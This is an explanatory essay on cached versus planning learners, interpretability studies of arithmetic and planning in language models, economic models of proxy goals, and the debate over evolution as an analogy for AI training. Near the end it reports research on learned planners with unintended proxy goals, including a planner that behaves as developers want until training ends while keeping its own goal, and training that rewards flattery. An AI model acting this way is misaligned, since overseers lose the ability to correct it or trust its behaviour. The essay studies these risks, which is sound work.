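A cached learner, one that relies on its stored values, has to press in order to learn. Let its learning rate be 0.1, and let each trial end with the food, so that there is no later value to add. The first harmful press changes the stored value from 1 to 1 + 0.1 × (−1 − 1) = 0.8. After n presses the value is −1 + 2(0.9^n):

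| Harmful presses | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored value | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.06 | −0.04 |

The value turns negative only at the seventh press. By then the animal has lost seven units of reward and the planner has lost none, so the animal's regret (how much less reward it got than the best policy would have) is seven.

A learning rate of 0.5 would bring the value below zero after two presses. But an animal that learned this fast would also abandon a good lever after a couple of meals that were bad only by chance.

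The delay grows with the distance between the action and its result. Suppose the animal presses the lever and then walks to a tray, where it can only eat, and that both steps have a stored value of 1 with no discounting. The first harmful meal lowers the value of eating but not the value of pressing, because the animal updated the value of pressing on its way to the tray, when eating still had a value of 1. The reduction moves back one step per round, and the value of pressing turns negative only in the seventeenth round.

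### Rats that go on pressing

In the early 1980s the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson used this difference to find out which kind of learner a rat is. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then removed the lever and gave some of the rats pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. These rats came to refuse the pellets. A control group got the same pellets and injections at separate times, and kept eating the pellets. Finally, the experimenters gave all the rats the lever back and counted how often they pressed it.

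They delivered no pellets during this test. If pellets had arrived, a cached learner would also have pressed less after a few bad experiences, so a drop in pressing would not have distinguished it from a planner. Without pellets, every press earns a reward of zero, so a cached value falls along the same curve in both groups (0.9^n with the numbers above). A planner behaves differently from the first press, because it can combine two facts it learned separately: the lever brings pellets, and the pellets bring nausea.

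Adams reported in 1982 that the result depended on how much the rats had practised. Among rats that had made 100 rewarded presses, those with an aversion to the pellets pressed less than the controls. After 500 rewarded presses, rats with the aversion pressed about as often as the controls, even though they would no longer eat the pellets. The reward schedule also mattered. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams found in 1983 that rats stayed sensitive to the change in the food's value if faster pressing had earned them more food during training, but not if they could earn a pellet only after an interval had passed, however fast they pressed.

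Dickinson called the first kind of behaviour "action" and the second "habit". On his account, a habit links the sight of the lever directly to the press, with no stored value in between, whereas a Q-learner does store a value. Both a habit-driven rat and a Q-learner would keep pressing in the test, so the experiment can show that a rat isn't planning, but not which kind of stored rule it uses instead.

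### Two systems in one brain

Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain contains both a planner and a cached learner. The planner, which they placed in the prefrontal cortex, works out the value of an action by following a tree of its possible consequences. The cached learner, which they placed in the dorsolateral striatum, stores values much as Q-learning does. Both estimate future reward, and whichever is less uncertain controls the action.

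On this theory, practice produces habits because the two systems improve at different rates. The planner learns quickly from little experience, since a single fact about the pellets changes its estimate for every action that leads to them. The cached learner needs many trials, but its estimates eventually become reliable, while the planner still makes errors because it has to take shortcuts when searching a large tree of possible actions and outcomes. The theory also explains why rats that press from habit may still stop going to the food tray: that action is only one step from eating, so the planner has little to calculate.

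Evidence from brain damage supports the division. Other researchers had found that rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stayed sensitive to the food's loss of value even after long training, while rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex were insensitive to it after only a little training. Daw, Niv and Dayan knew of these findings when they built the theory, so the theory's fit with them is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

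Researchers have had trouble producing such habits in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported a success in 2009. They trained volunteers to press buttons for two snacks, then had them eat one until they were tired of it. Volunteers with one day's practice pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those with three days' practice did not. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues described five failed attempts, in which longer training did not make people less sensitive to a fall in the value of what they were working for.

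One explanation is that volunteers in these experiments have time to think. Robert Hardwick and colleagues tested this in 2019 by training people to press a particular key for each of several symbols, then changing some of the pairings. People with days of practice could follow the new pairings when they had time, but often pressed the old key when they had to respond within a fraction of a second. The stored answer seems to be ready first, and a person with slightly more time can overrule it. Millidge wrote that people's responses in familiar tasks are almost entirely amortised. The failed experiments suggest that this claim is too strong, at least for tasks that leave time to reconsider.

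### Narrow rules inside language models

Researchers can look for stored rules directly in a trained network. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) did this for four language models that answered short sums such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps. They ran a model on one sum, replaced the output of a single component with its output from a different sum, and measured how much the model's answer shifted. A large shift means that the component plays a part in the calculation.

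The important components included neurons, the network's simplest units. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep most of the model's performance. Many responded to a recognisable pattern. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the probability of every number in that range. Others responded to even operands or to results with a particular remainder.

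Several of these rules together can give an answer that none gives alone. Suppose one neuron boosts results from 150 to 180, a second boosts results ending in 8, and a third boosts results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the correct answer, gets a boost from all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and place it somewhere between an algorithm and a memorised table of sums.

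In Llama-3-8B, the model they studied most closely, the researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to a heuristic of this sort. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic reduced accuracy on sums that fitted its pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and reduced it less on other sums. When the model got a sum wrong, the matching neurons gave the correct answer less total support than when it got a sum right. The sums it got wrong had slightly more matching neurons, although the researchers had expected it to fail on sums that too few heuristics covered. The researchers used categories that people could recognise and define, which may differ from those the network uses. The models also treated a number like 226 as a single symbol, which rules out the column-by-column method that children learn.

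Such rules can depend closely on the form of a question. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same problems in numerals and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in numerals, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. They located the 1% of units in each model that mattered most for numerals, and measured how much each worded problem relied on them. Models almost always got a problem wrong when it barely engaged those units, and were more likely to get it right when it did engage them, though they still often failed.

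Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models arithmetic problems written as symbols, word problems and Python code, and identified a small set of neurons that the models used in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the activity of those neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication, while copying randomly chosen neurons repaired almost none.

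These two results are compatible. Naganna and colleagues identified the shared neurons from problems the models had solved, and de Varda and colleagues also found that correct answers relied more on the units for numerals. A model may have one set of arithmetic rules that some wordings fail to trigger properly. But the repairs are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the copied activity came from a run that had already solved the same sum and may have carried the answer. Also, on average, only 31% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same heuristic categories in all three formats.

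### Planning inside language models

A short sum requires little looking ahead, so researchers test for planning with tasks where an early word depends on a later one. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) asked models to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. They count a model as planning if it represents the later word internally and that representation causes the model both to produce the word and to prepare for it, as "an" does here.

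Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen-3 family of models. The smallest always chose "a", the more common article. The version with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. In this larger model, they found features that stood for "accountant" and raised the probability of "an". Switching these features off made the model worse at choosing "an", and boosting them where it had failed often corrected the error.

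In rhyming couplets, a longer task, even the large Qwen models often identified a suitable rhyme in advance but rarely shaped the rest of the line to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen contrast this with earlier work finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, did prepare for its rhymes.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show how easily a researcher could mistake stored information for a plan. They studied three families of models, with up to 70 billion parameters, writing rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each family, a simple statistical test could detect information about the coming rhyme in the model's internal state at the end of the first line. They then replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. The second line switched to the new rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63% of attempts. The other models took the rhyme from the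 last word of the first line and hardly used the information at the line break. The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and has an uncertainty range of 48% to 78%, but the contrast with the other models is clear.

All of these studies look for planning that a model does before it writes a word. A model needs less of this planning if it can write out its reasoning.

### A game-playing agent that learned to plan

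The strongest evidence that training can produce a planner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent trained by a model-free method. Its designers gave it no model of the game and no search procedure, but they did give it a memory laid out like the board. The agent runs its calculation three times before each move.

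Bush and colleagues trained simple statistical probes to predict from this memory, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter and the direction in which it would next push a box off. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some examples the agent began with an obvious route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one.

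To check that the agent used these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then altered its memory to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. When they did this in the final layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of the same size had these effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

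When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, its plans became more accurate with each further round of calculation. During training, the agent began to solve more levels with this extra time at about the point when the plans became readable in its memory. An agent that only followed a fixed list of reactions would not benefit from extra time. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists of selected examples. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a few related agents, but leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

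The commenters who doubted Millidge's division had a point, because "amortised" describes how the agent was trained, and that training stored a way of searching in it. The agent's repeated calculation also fits his view that a search needs a structure that allows iteration.

This agent could still fail a version of the lever test. It could plan around extra boxes and walls that appeared mid-level, but Bush and colleagues never changed what counted as success. If putting boxes on targets began to do harm, an agent with the same stored goal could keep planning routes to the targets, as Deep Blue would keep guarding its pieces if the rules changed.

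## Why evolution and training produce agents with proxy goals

People plan with great skill to get food and sex, but few plan to leave as many descendants as they can, even though selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, argue that animals have proxy goals such as food and sex because no animal understands the world perfectly. An agent that wanted only descendants and did understand the world perfectly would still eat and court when this led to descendants, and would stop when it didn't. They show that selection would favour this agent over one that also valued eating and sex for themselves.

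Selection can easily adjust the strength of a desire, but building in knowledge is much harder. Some animals like carrots a little more than others. Those whose taste for carrots suits their needs leave more offspring, so that taste spreads without any animal knowing about vitamin A. In contrast, a random sexual encounter between humans leads to a birth about 2% of the time, and the chance varies with the partner's age and health. A brain that held such facts from birth, and could use them to work out the value of each encounter, would need far more inherited detail than a stronger or weaker urge. An individual also could not learn by trial and error how each nutrient affects healthy births in time to use the knowledge.

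### A model of the taste for eating

In Samuelson and Swinkels' model, an agent can accept or reject an option such as a meal. It then either succeeds, which means that it survives long enough to reproduce, or fails. Its probability of success is p if it accepts and q if it rejects, so the true gain from accepting is:

Δ = p − q

The agent doesn't observe p or q. It has noisy evidence about each, which it turns into two estimated probabilities, and the difference between these is its estimate of the gain, δ. Success has a utility of 1 and failure a utility of 0. The act of accepting has a utility of its own, y, whatever happens afterwards. The agent therefore accepts when:

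y + δ > 0

Let y be how much an agent values eating for its own sake. An agent with y = 0 eats only because it believes that eating will help it survive. If y is positive, eating is also a proxy goal. Selection favours the y that gives the highest chance of success.

Suppose y starts at zero, so that the agent is indifferent when its estimate of the gain is exactly zero. Take all the cases in which it is indifferent and average the true gain over them. If the average is positive, the agent is passing up options that would help it, and a slight taste for accepting would correct this. If the average is negative, a slight distaste would help. The same reasoning applies at any other value of y, where the agent is indifferent when δ = −y. The best y is therefore the one at which these borderline cases have an average true gain of zero:

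𝔼[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

The result assumes that the average true gain never falls as the agent's estimate rises.

When a flawless information processor estimates a gain of zero, the true gain averages zero, so the best value of y, its taste for eating, is zero. It still makes mistakes because its evidence is noisy, but a taste for eating would not reduce them. An agent that misjudges other cases could also do best with y = 0 if its errors happened to cancel out among the borderline cases. Samuelson and Swinkels show that almost any small change in the environment would upset this coincidence.

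Only errors in borderline cases matter, because y changes no other decisions. Suppose that when the agent estimates a gain of δ, the true gain averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. If its estimates average 0.6, it overestimates the gain on average, since the true average is 0.4. But when it estimates a small loss of 0.2, the true gain averages zero, so its best y is 0.2. Selection would give this agent a taste for something it already overrates, because it is too pessimistic in close cases and would accept in most of the overrated cases anyway.

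The best y also grows as the agent's estimates become less informative. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of blinking, which people can put off for only a few seconds before the urge becomes too strong. A person's reasons for not blinking are unlikely to have been a good guide to whether putting it off was safe.

Their model also suggests that selection has to supply a desire for a step towards having descendants only when the agent can't reliably work out the value of that step. An agent that likes sex and can work out which behaviour leads to it needs no separate taste for courtship. People's desire for sex suggests that they are better at working out how to get it than at calculating its benefits.

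### When the agent's errors change

A taste that corrects one error will make the opposite error worse. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent's estimate δ of the gain from accepting is too low by 0.1 on average. The best taste for accepting then adds y = 0.1 to the estimate, so the agent accepts whenever δ is above −0.1, which is exactly when accepting helps on average.

If conditions change so that the agent's estimate of the gain, δ, is too high by 0.1 on average, the true gain averages δ − 0.1, and the agent should accept only when δ is above 0.1. But its taste has not changed, so it wrongly accepts whenever δ is between −0.1 and 0.1. If δ is spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, this happens in 20% of cases.

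An agent with no preference for accepting would make some mistakes in both conditions. The table gives the share of wrong decisions, then the regret, which here is the average loss in the probability of success per decision.

| | Agent underestimates by 0.1 | Agent overestimates by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| y = 0.1 | 0%, 0.000 | 20%, 0.020 |
| y = 0 | 10%, 0.005 | 10%, 0.005 |

The agent with the taste does better on average as long as fewer than a quarter of its decisions come after the change. Regret rises with the square of the distance between the agent's y and the best y, since a greater distance means both more wrong decisions and worse ones. After the change, the agent with the taste is twice as far from the best y as the agent without it, so its regret is four times as large.

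Samuelson and Swinkels give an example of such a change. The desire to put on 20 pounds of fat before winter suited people who faced starvation, but most of their readers have very different odds of starving.

### Temptation and fear

An agent's errors also differ between settings, so a single y has to be a compromise. A hunter deciding whether to set out has fairly good information, because he can see where the game is and how dangerous the trip looks this year. He is less reliable at judging whether he needs to eat, since famine can follow many years of plenty. A strong taste for steak would send him hunting on days when he should stay at home, but a weak one would let him leave a steak uneaten.

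To solve this problem, Samuelson and Swinkels add a second quantity to the model, z, which is the utility of turning down food that the agent can see or smell. If z is negative, an uneaten steak on the table makes the hunter feel worse, which pushes him to eat it without also pushing him to hunt. They think this is why people find cashews hard to resist on the coffee table and easy to leave in the pantry. On this account, temptation would have been useful to our ancestors and is not simply a result of modern conditions, although it leads people to do things that may look irrational, such as putting the cashews away before dinner.

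They explain the fear of snakes in a similar way. Suppose crossing a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and a traveller who isn't bitten has no sign of the danger. A poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 of those who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is twice as deadly, but most people who eat one learn it is poisonous and never eat it again. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe will keep crossing it until a snake kills him. Selection should therefore favour a fear of snakes that persists even when a person has reason to think a swamp is safe.

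These explanations fit everyday observation, but Samuelson and Swinkels chose their examples knowing how people behave, and they didn't test the explanations. The model is stronger as a proof that proxy goals can be the best selection can achieve when agents reason imperfectly.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, model natural selection as an employer who hires an agent and sets its utility function. The best utility function depends on what information the agent has. If the agent has all the relevant information, including whatever past selection reflects, its best utility function is fitness alone. If the genes could specify the best act for every local circumstance, the agent could be an automaton with no need to reason about fitness. Real animals fall in between, because a long history of selection reflects the value of food, while only the individual can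 see where the food is. In that case, the best utility function is fitness plus an extra term that rewards or penalises particular acts. In their worked example, this term grows as the inherited information becomes more reliable relative to what the individual can observe.

### Learning from meals instead of children

Proxy goals can also help an agent in unfamiliar surroundings. Suppose a forager moves to a new valley with two fishing sites. If she cared only about descendants, she would have to learn which site led to more children, and she would have too few children to tell.

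Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give a simple example of the problem. Option A produces two offspring with a probability of 2/3 and one offspring otherwise. Option B produces two with a probability of 1/3 and one otherwise. An agent tries each option once, then commits to the one that produced more, or tosses a coin if they tie. It chooses A with this probability:

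(2/3 × 2/3) + 1/2 × (4/9) = 2/3

An agent that experiments settles on the worse option, B, one time in three. Agents that choose A average 1.67 offspring and agents that choose B average 1.33, so agents that experiment average 1.56 from the option they settle on.

An inherited preference for A would prevent this mistake, but only if A had been the better option for many generations. Selection can't have given the forager a preference between two sites that none of her ancestors saw. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, argues that selection can instead give her a desire for food, which both sites supply. Fish arrive every day, so she can compare the sites within weeks. She inherited the desire because eating helped her ancestors survive and have children, so she only has to learn how many fish each site supplies.

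Robson compares this with Deep Blue, which could not search to the end of a game and so scored positions partly by the pieces left on the board. Programmers could use many complete games to work out what each piece was worth, just as selection tests a desire for food over many complete lives.

In Robson's formal model, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options whose payoffs it does not know, which statisticians call a two-armed bandit problem. An agent with the right utility function for food can maximise its expected number of offspring by following a simple rule, without any beliefs about probabilities. Conversely, any rule that achieves this maximum for every possible set of payoffs must behave as if it contained that utility function, according to the abstract of *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001).

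Real animals can learn well in such problems. In a 1978 experiment that Robson cites, great tits chose between two options with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food at first to find out which option was better and came within 5% of the highest possible payoff.

This argument is compatible with the idea that proxies fail in new conditions, because it concerns a different kind of novelty. The valley is new to the forager, but fish are as nourishing there as anywhere else. If one site supplied something that tasted like fish but had no nutritional value, her desire for tasty food would soon lead her to prefer it. Fast learning helps her get more of the proxy, tasty food, but this raises her fitness only as long as tasty food is also nourishing.

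### Searching for the best reward

Computer scientists have tested similar ideas by experiment. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Singh, Lewis and Barto separated an agent's fitness, which the researchers measured, from the reward it learned from. They then looked for the reward function that produced the fittest agents:

r* = argmax 𝔼[F(h)], for r in R

R is the set of available reward functions, h is the history of an agent that learns from reward r over its lifetime, and F(h) is the agent's fitness. 𝔼 averages over the environments the agent might face. Singh and colleagues call r* the optimal reward function.

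Their first experiment used a 6-by-6 grid divided by walls into four rooms. For each agent, they placed food in one corner and water in another, and the agent lived for 75,000 steps. Its fitness rose by one for each step on which it was not hungry, and eating kept hunger away for only one step. Drinking did not add to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After drinking, it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again on each step. The agent learned by Q-learning, which stores a value for each action and corrects it after each reward.

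The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each giving a reward for every combination of hunger and thirst. The fittest agents learned from these rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Although fitness came from eating alone, the best reward function penalised a hungry agent for also being thirsty. This penalty was 0.04, the difference between the two values in the top row. Every reward function that beat the best eating-only one included some penalty for thirst. When the penalty was too large, agents stayed near the water and ate too rarely.

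The agent could have learned to drink without this penalty, because Q-learning eventually finds the best policy and drinking is part of the best way to eat. But an agent rewarded only for food has to discover that water matters before it can eat regularly. The penalty builds in the importance of water, which held in every environment, and leaves the agent to learn where the food and water are.

A second experiment produced something like curiosity. Singh and colleagues placed two boxes in corners of the grid, and the agent could get food by opening a closed box and eating on the next step. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions made a hungry agent prefer a half-open box to other states, even if the box was empty. These agents learned to open boxes before there was any food in them, so they could feed themselves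 as soon as it appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, asked when a designer should give an agent a goal other than the designer's own. They simulated a bird hunting for worms on a grid with three corridors. Each time the bird ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird could plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and the longest plan it ever needed was eight steps. They compared a bird rewarded only for eating with one also rewarded for doing things it had not done recently in the same place.

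The extra reward helped considerably when a bird could plan ahead, but by fewer than eight steps. In some cases it was worth at least as much as two more steps of planning. It didn't help a bird that couldn't plan at all, which moved at random whatever the reward, or one that could plan eight or more steps, which already behaved optimally.

In another version, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but couldn't see a worm until it reached the worm's square. It also kept no record of which corridors it had just searched.

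| Bird | Worms eaten per million steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded for eating only | about 9 |
| Moving at random | 6,000 |
| Best mix of rewards | 74,500 |
| Able to remember where it had searched | 115,300 |

The bird that pursued the designer's goal directly did far worse than one that moved at random. In the best mix of rewards, doing something new had almost seven times the weight of eating.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without such limits gains nothing from a goal other than its designer's, which agrees with Samuelson and Swinkels' result about flawless information processors. A proxy can still carry over to a new environment if the agent's limitation stays the same. In two other worlds, the bird's model of its surroundings was wrong in certain places, and the best reward functions penalised it for going where it predicted badly. With the reward function that suited a world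 with a dark room, the bird got 0.078 worms per step in a world with a powerful fan. It got 0.081 with the best reward function found for the fan world, and 0.034 when rewarded only for eating.

All these experiments used tiny worlds, and the researchers deliberately searched for good proxies. The results show that a proxy goal can serve a limited agent better than the real one, but they don't show that ordinary training would produce such a goal.

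### How training could select a proxy goal

Developers usually choose how to score a neural network's behaviour rather than what its goal is. The training algorithm then adjusts the network until it scores well. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask what happens if the resulting network is itself a planner with a goal. They call the training algorithm the base optimiser and the learned planner a mesa-optimiser.

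A network may not need a goal at all. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, and most organisms, such as plants, follow inherited rules without planning. Hubinger and colleagues use a rough model to explain why varied tasks should favour planners. Training has a fixed amount of effort, P, to spend on improving the network. It can spend f(x) of this on building a planner of strength x and divide the rest among rules for N different situations. The total effort applied to each situation is then:

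(P − f(x)) / N + x

The network can apply the planner's full strength to whichever situation it is in, so that strength is not divided by N. Suppose P is 100 and a planner of strength 5 uses 40 of it. With two situations, putting all 100 units into rules gives 50 for each, while building the planner and putting the rest into rules gives 35. With twenty situations, rules alone give 5 and the combination gives 8. Hubinger and colleagues accept that the model rests on many questionable simplifications. They also had no clear example of a network that had learned to plan, though the Sokoban agent is now one.

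If training does produce a planner, it selects the planner by its behaviour, not its goal. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to find its way through mazes to a door, and every door in training is red. An agent that wants to reach doors and one that wants to reach red things would score equally well in training. In a maze with a blue door and red objects elsewhere, they would go to different places. Because many more goals fit the training data than the developers had in mind, Hubinger and colleagues expect most planners that score well to have a goal the developers did not intend.

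They also suggest that training might produce a proxy goal instead of the intended one partly because a proxy takes less computing to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe might slightly reduce its chance of having children twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can skip this reasoning and use the effort to make better plans. Developers who penalise slow networks may therefore encourage proxy goals, although the penalty also makes a network less likely to become a planner at all.

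Another reason is that a proxy can be simpler to describe than the intended goal. Early humans could see food and feel pain, but they could not learn from observation that DNA existed. To care about spreading their genes, they would have needed an inborn description of genes and of everything that affects how well genes spread. Many training methods favour simple solutions, and among the many possible proxies for an intended goal, some will probably be simpler than that goal.

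Training may also produce proxies before the intended goal. A planner that pursues a proxy has to predict how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the intended goal through the same steps, it must also understand how the proxy affects the goal, and that understanding is useless until it can predict its effects on the proxy. Training improves a network in small steps that must each raise the score, so Hubinger and colleagues expect a network to become good at pursuing proxies first, and perhaps to pursue the intended goal later.

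They describe several ways in which a planner can do well in training with a goal other than the intended one, and illustrate most of them with a robot that its developers want to clean floors:

- **Side-effect alignment.** The robot wants to sweep dusty floors as many times as possible, and clean floors are a side effect. If it gets the chance, it will scatter the dust and sweep it up again.
- **Instrumental alignment.** The robot wants dust in its vacuum cleaner, and cleaning floors is the easiest way to get it. In a home with potted plants, it may vacuum up the soil.
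- **Approximate alignment.** The network cannot represent the intended goal exactly, so it pursues something close to it.
- **Suboptimality alignment.** The robot wants as little stuff as possible to exist, and cleans because it wrongly believes that this destroys the dirt. If it learns the truth, it will stop cleaning.

Side-effect and instrumental alignment are both forms of proxy alignment, and a goal can combine them. A robot that valued the hum of its motor would clean floors well, because running the motor produces both the hum and a clean floor.

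Suboptimality alignment is unusual because better information makes the robot less useful. In Samuelson and Swinkels' model, better information reduces the need for a proxy, but only if selection can then adjust y to suit the better-informed agent. A robot that learns more about the world but keeps its old goal may pursue that goal more effectively.

In a comment on *The Inner Alignment Problem* (2019), an online version of part of the paper, the AI researcher Rohin Shah noticed a trade-off in these arguments. Conditions that favour simple rules make a learned planner less likely, but make any planner that does arise more likely to pursue a proxy. Evan Hubinger agreed that this is generally true but doubted that it always holds.

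### The dispute over evolution as a guide to AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely heavily on the example of evolution in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Hanson's summary in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), they argue that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind is little help in predicting what it will want in other conditions. Someone who knew only that selection favours reproduction would hardly have predicted that people would enjoy ice cream, sucralose (a calorie-free sweetener) or sex with contraception. Likewise, they argue, developers cannot predict what a trained AI will want once it has options it never had in training.

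Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking why the problem might appear only later. The difference between tasty and healthy food became large only when people could manufacture fast food. As an AI's abilities grow, he expects its helpfulness to break down in the same way.

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to the book, compares evolution with gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each number in a network in the direction that improves the network's score. Both methods blindly adjust internal parameters until the outward behaviour meets some requirement, though Yudkowsky and Soares also recognise differences between them.

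Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who developed shard theory, an account of how values form, think the comparison between evolution and training is misleading. Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward is best understood as strengthening whatever computations in an agent led to the rewarded action. Evolution, by contrast, could change a brain's circuits only indirectly, through genes. Genes shaped the brain's reward system and how it learns, and each person then acquired most of their particular desires through experience.

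On this view, AI training has more in common with learning during one person's life than with evolution. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope points out that the animals in a generation take many billions of learning steps between them, and almost everything they learn is lost when they die. Selection then slightly changes how common each inherited trait is. Training a network instead directly changes the connections that produce its behaviour. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope argues that human values form fairly simply, by principles not very different from those of current machine learning.

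Pope applies this to the ice cream example by treating a person's own experiences, rather than the history of the species, as the training data. On this view, people learn to like ice cream because their reward system responds when they eat it. The equivalent in an AI would be a developer rewarding bad behaviour and getting more of it. Pope therefore denies that the example illustrates the failure that worries Yudkowsky, in which an AI learns from good rewards and still ends up with the wrong goal.

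A reader asked Pope whether he was proposing that developers simply use the true reward function. He replied that he was proposing nothing and was only disputing the example. But his point offers limited reassurance, because developers have no perfect measure of what they want and often reward whatever human raters approve of. If raters sometimes approve of flattery or confident errors, training will strengthen those too.

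Another reply is to accept the comparison with a single lifetime and still reach much the same conclusion as Yudkowsky and Soares. Suppose a designer on the savannah 100,000 years ago had wanted humans to have high inclusive fitness and had built their reward systems herself. She could have rewarded them for sweet food, sex and the approval of friends. They would have learned to want these things, or whatever reliably came with them, and their descendants could still have invented contraception. Replacing selection with a designer changes little, as long as she cannot reward fitness itself or come back to make corrections.

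Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* defends the analogy between evolution and gradient descent mathematically. Under a few assumptions, the average change in any trait from one generation to the next follows the gradient of fitness, the direction in which fitness rises fastest. Gradient descent makes the same sort of change far more efficiently. This answers the objection that the two processes adjust things in different ways, but not Pope's objection that they adjust different things. Genes are more like the reward function and settings that a developer chooses before training, while a network's connections are more like those of a brain that has already learned.

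Other critics think selective breeding is a better comparison. The post *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* develops this idea. A dog breeder who wants friendly dogs can observe each litter, choose which dogs to breed, and respond if something goes wrong, whereas nobody watches for unwanted results in natural selection. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has suggested that if careful people kept breeding animals for intelligence and friendliness, the process might not break down until the animals were far more capable than humans, though no one has tried this. A breeder also faces the difficulty that Hubinger and colleagues described, because she selects dogs by their behaviour, and dogs can behave well for different reasons.

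In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about this dispute, one speaker objects that developers routinely train networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. This is good evidence that training can produce the intended behaviour in familiar conditions, but weaker evidence about goals, because an agent pursuing a close proxy for the intended goal would also succeed in those conditions. Researchers have since trained agents that keep their skills in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal.

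The human example has exceptions too, since many people want children. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, Scott Alexander writes that he wants children but has no wish to donate to hundreds of sperm banks. He concludes that wanting children is another proxy, perhaps a more robust one than wanting sex. Knowing why evolution gave him a sex drive has also not made him want reproduction instead of sex.

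Hubinger and colleagues use the same analogy but say in a footnote that they don't expect it to survive intense scrutiny. They present it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that an outer process can produce a planner with a goal of its own. Pope's objections don't refute this modest claim, but they do count against using evolution to estimate how often or how badly AI training will go wrong, because evolution could not reward fitness directly in the brain, inspect the results or revise its methods.

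The economic models suggest another difference between evolution and training. Early humans could not have known about genes, and Samuelson and Swinkels' explanation of proxy goals depends on this kind of ignorance. A language model, however, has read a great deal about what its developers want. If it understands their goal well enough, a proxy no longer gives it much advantage, and further training could in principle replace the proxy with the goal itself. Selection has not had time to do the same in humans, who have known about genes for only a few generations. But Hubinger and colleagues describe how a well-informed planner could also score well in further training while keeping its proxy goal, by behaving as its developers want until training ends.

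## How new conditions separate a rule from the value it tracked

A rule that was right in every case that shaped it can still be wrong in a new one, because past cases usually fit several rules. Suppose a woman sorts mushrooms by three yes-or-no cues: whether the cap is red, whether the stem has a ring, and whether the mushroom grows on wood. The cues divide mushrooms into eight kinds. Five of these grow in her valley, and she has learned which of them are safe to eat. Each of the other three could be safe or poisonous, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules agree with everything she has learned. For each kind she hasn't seen, four of these rules classify it as safe and four as poisonous. Gathering more mushrooms from the same valley would not eliminate any of the eight rules.

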